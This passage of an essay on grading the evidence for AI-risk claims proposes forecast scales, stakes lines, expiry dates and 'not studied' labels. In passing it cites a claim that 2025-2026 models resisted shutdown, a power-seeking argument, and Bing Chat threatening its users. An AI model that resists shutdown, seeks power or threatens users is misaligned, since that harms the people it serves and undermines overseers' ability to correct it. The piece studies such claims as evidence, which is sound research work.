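A separate scale for forecasts could grade each premise as contradicted, untested, tested on today's systems, or confirmed across several generations of models. The premises of the power-seeking argument would then get a mixture of grades, while those of the revenge forecast would all be graded untested.

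*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) already does something similar for research on world models, the parts of an AI system that predict what will follow from its actions. It records how directly a study tests the world model, and separately records whether the test got as far as a prediction, a plan, actual behaviour or continued operation. A single grade would hide the difference between a direct test that shows only a bad prediction and a less direct one that shows a robot misbehaving. The paper also ties each claim to its conditions and model version, and marks the claim as incomplete if a detail is missing.

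The shutdown claim needs a recorded departure from GRADE's rules, because the exception for medical harms fits it in purpose but not in wording. Recording departures also lets readers check for bias. If a grader's departures were equally likely to raise or lower a grade, nine or more out of ten would raise it only about 1% of the time. There may be a good explanation for such a pattern, such as a rule that is always too harsh, but the panel should ask for it.

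The **stakes** line should state how many people the harm could affect and whether anyone could undo it. The worst case for the biology claim is an epidemic, which nobody could undo. For the jobs claim, it is a generation that starts its careers late or not at all, which governments could partly repair. The stakes must not change the grade, and they need their own evidence. Otherwise, the most frightening claim will get priority even if its worst case is poorly supported.

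**Expiry dates.** The United Nations panel writes that "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision", and an expiry date sets when that revision is due. The right date depends on the claim. The grade for the shutdown claim needs none, because the claim is only about models of 2025 and 2026. A grade for what "current models" can do in a laboratory might last six months, or until the next major release. A full laboratory trial takes longer than that, so the grade would often expire before a new trial could update it. An expired grade needs to be checked again, but expiry doesn't mean the finding was wrong.

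If a panel can adopt only one of these, the line for stakes is the best choice. It takes a few sentences, requires no change to the grading rules and prevents the most dangerous misreading. Expiry dates are the next priority for any claim about current models. Separate scales take the most work because someone has to design and test them, but without them a panel can say little that is useful about future systems.

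None of the four helps with harms that nobody has measured. A panel can at least write "not studied" instead of "very low", so that readers don't mistake a lack of research for weak evidence. It can also name whoever holds the missing evidence, such as Microsoft in the entry on why Bing Chat threatened its users.
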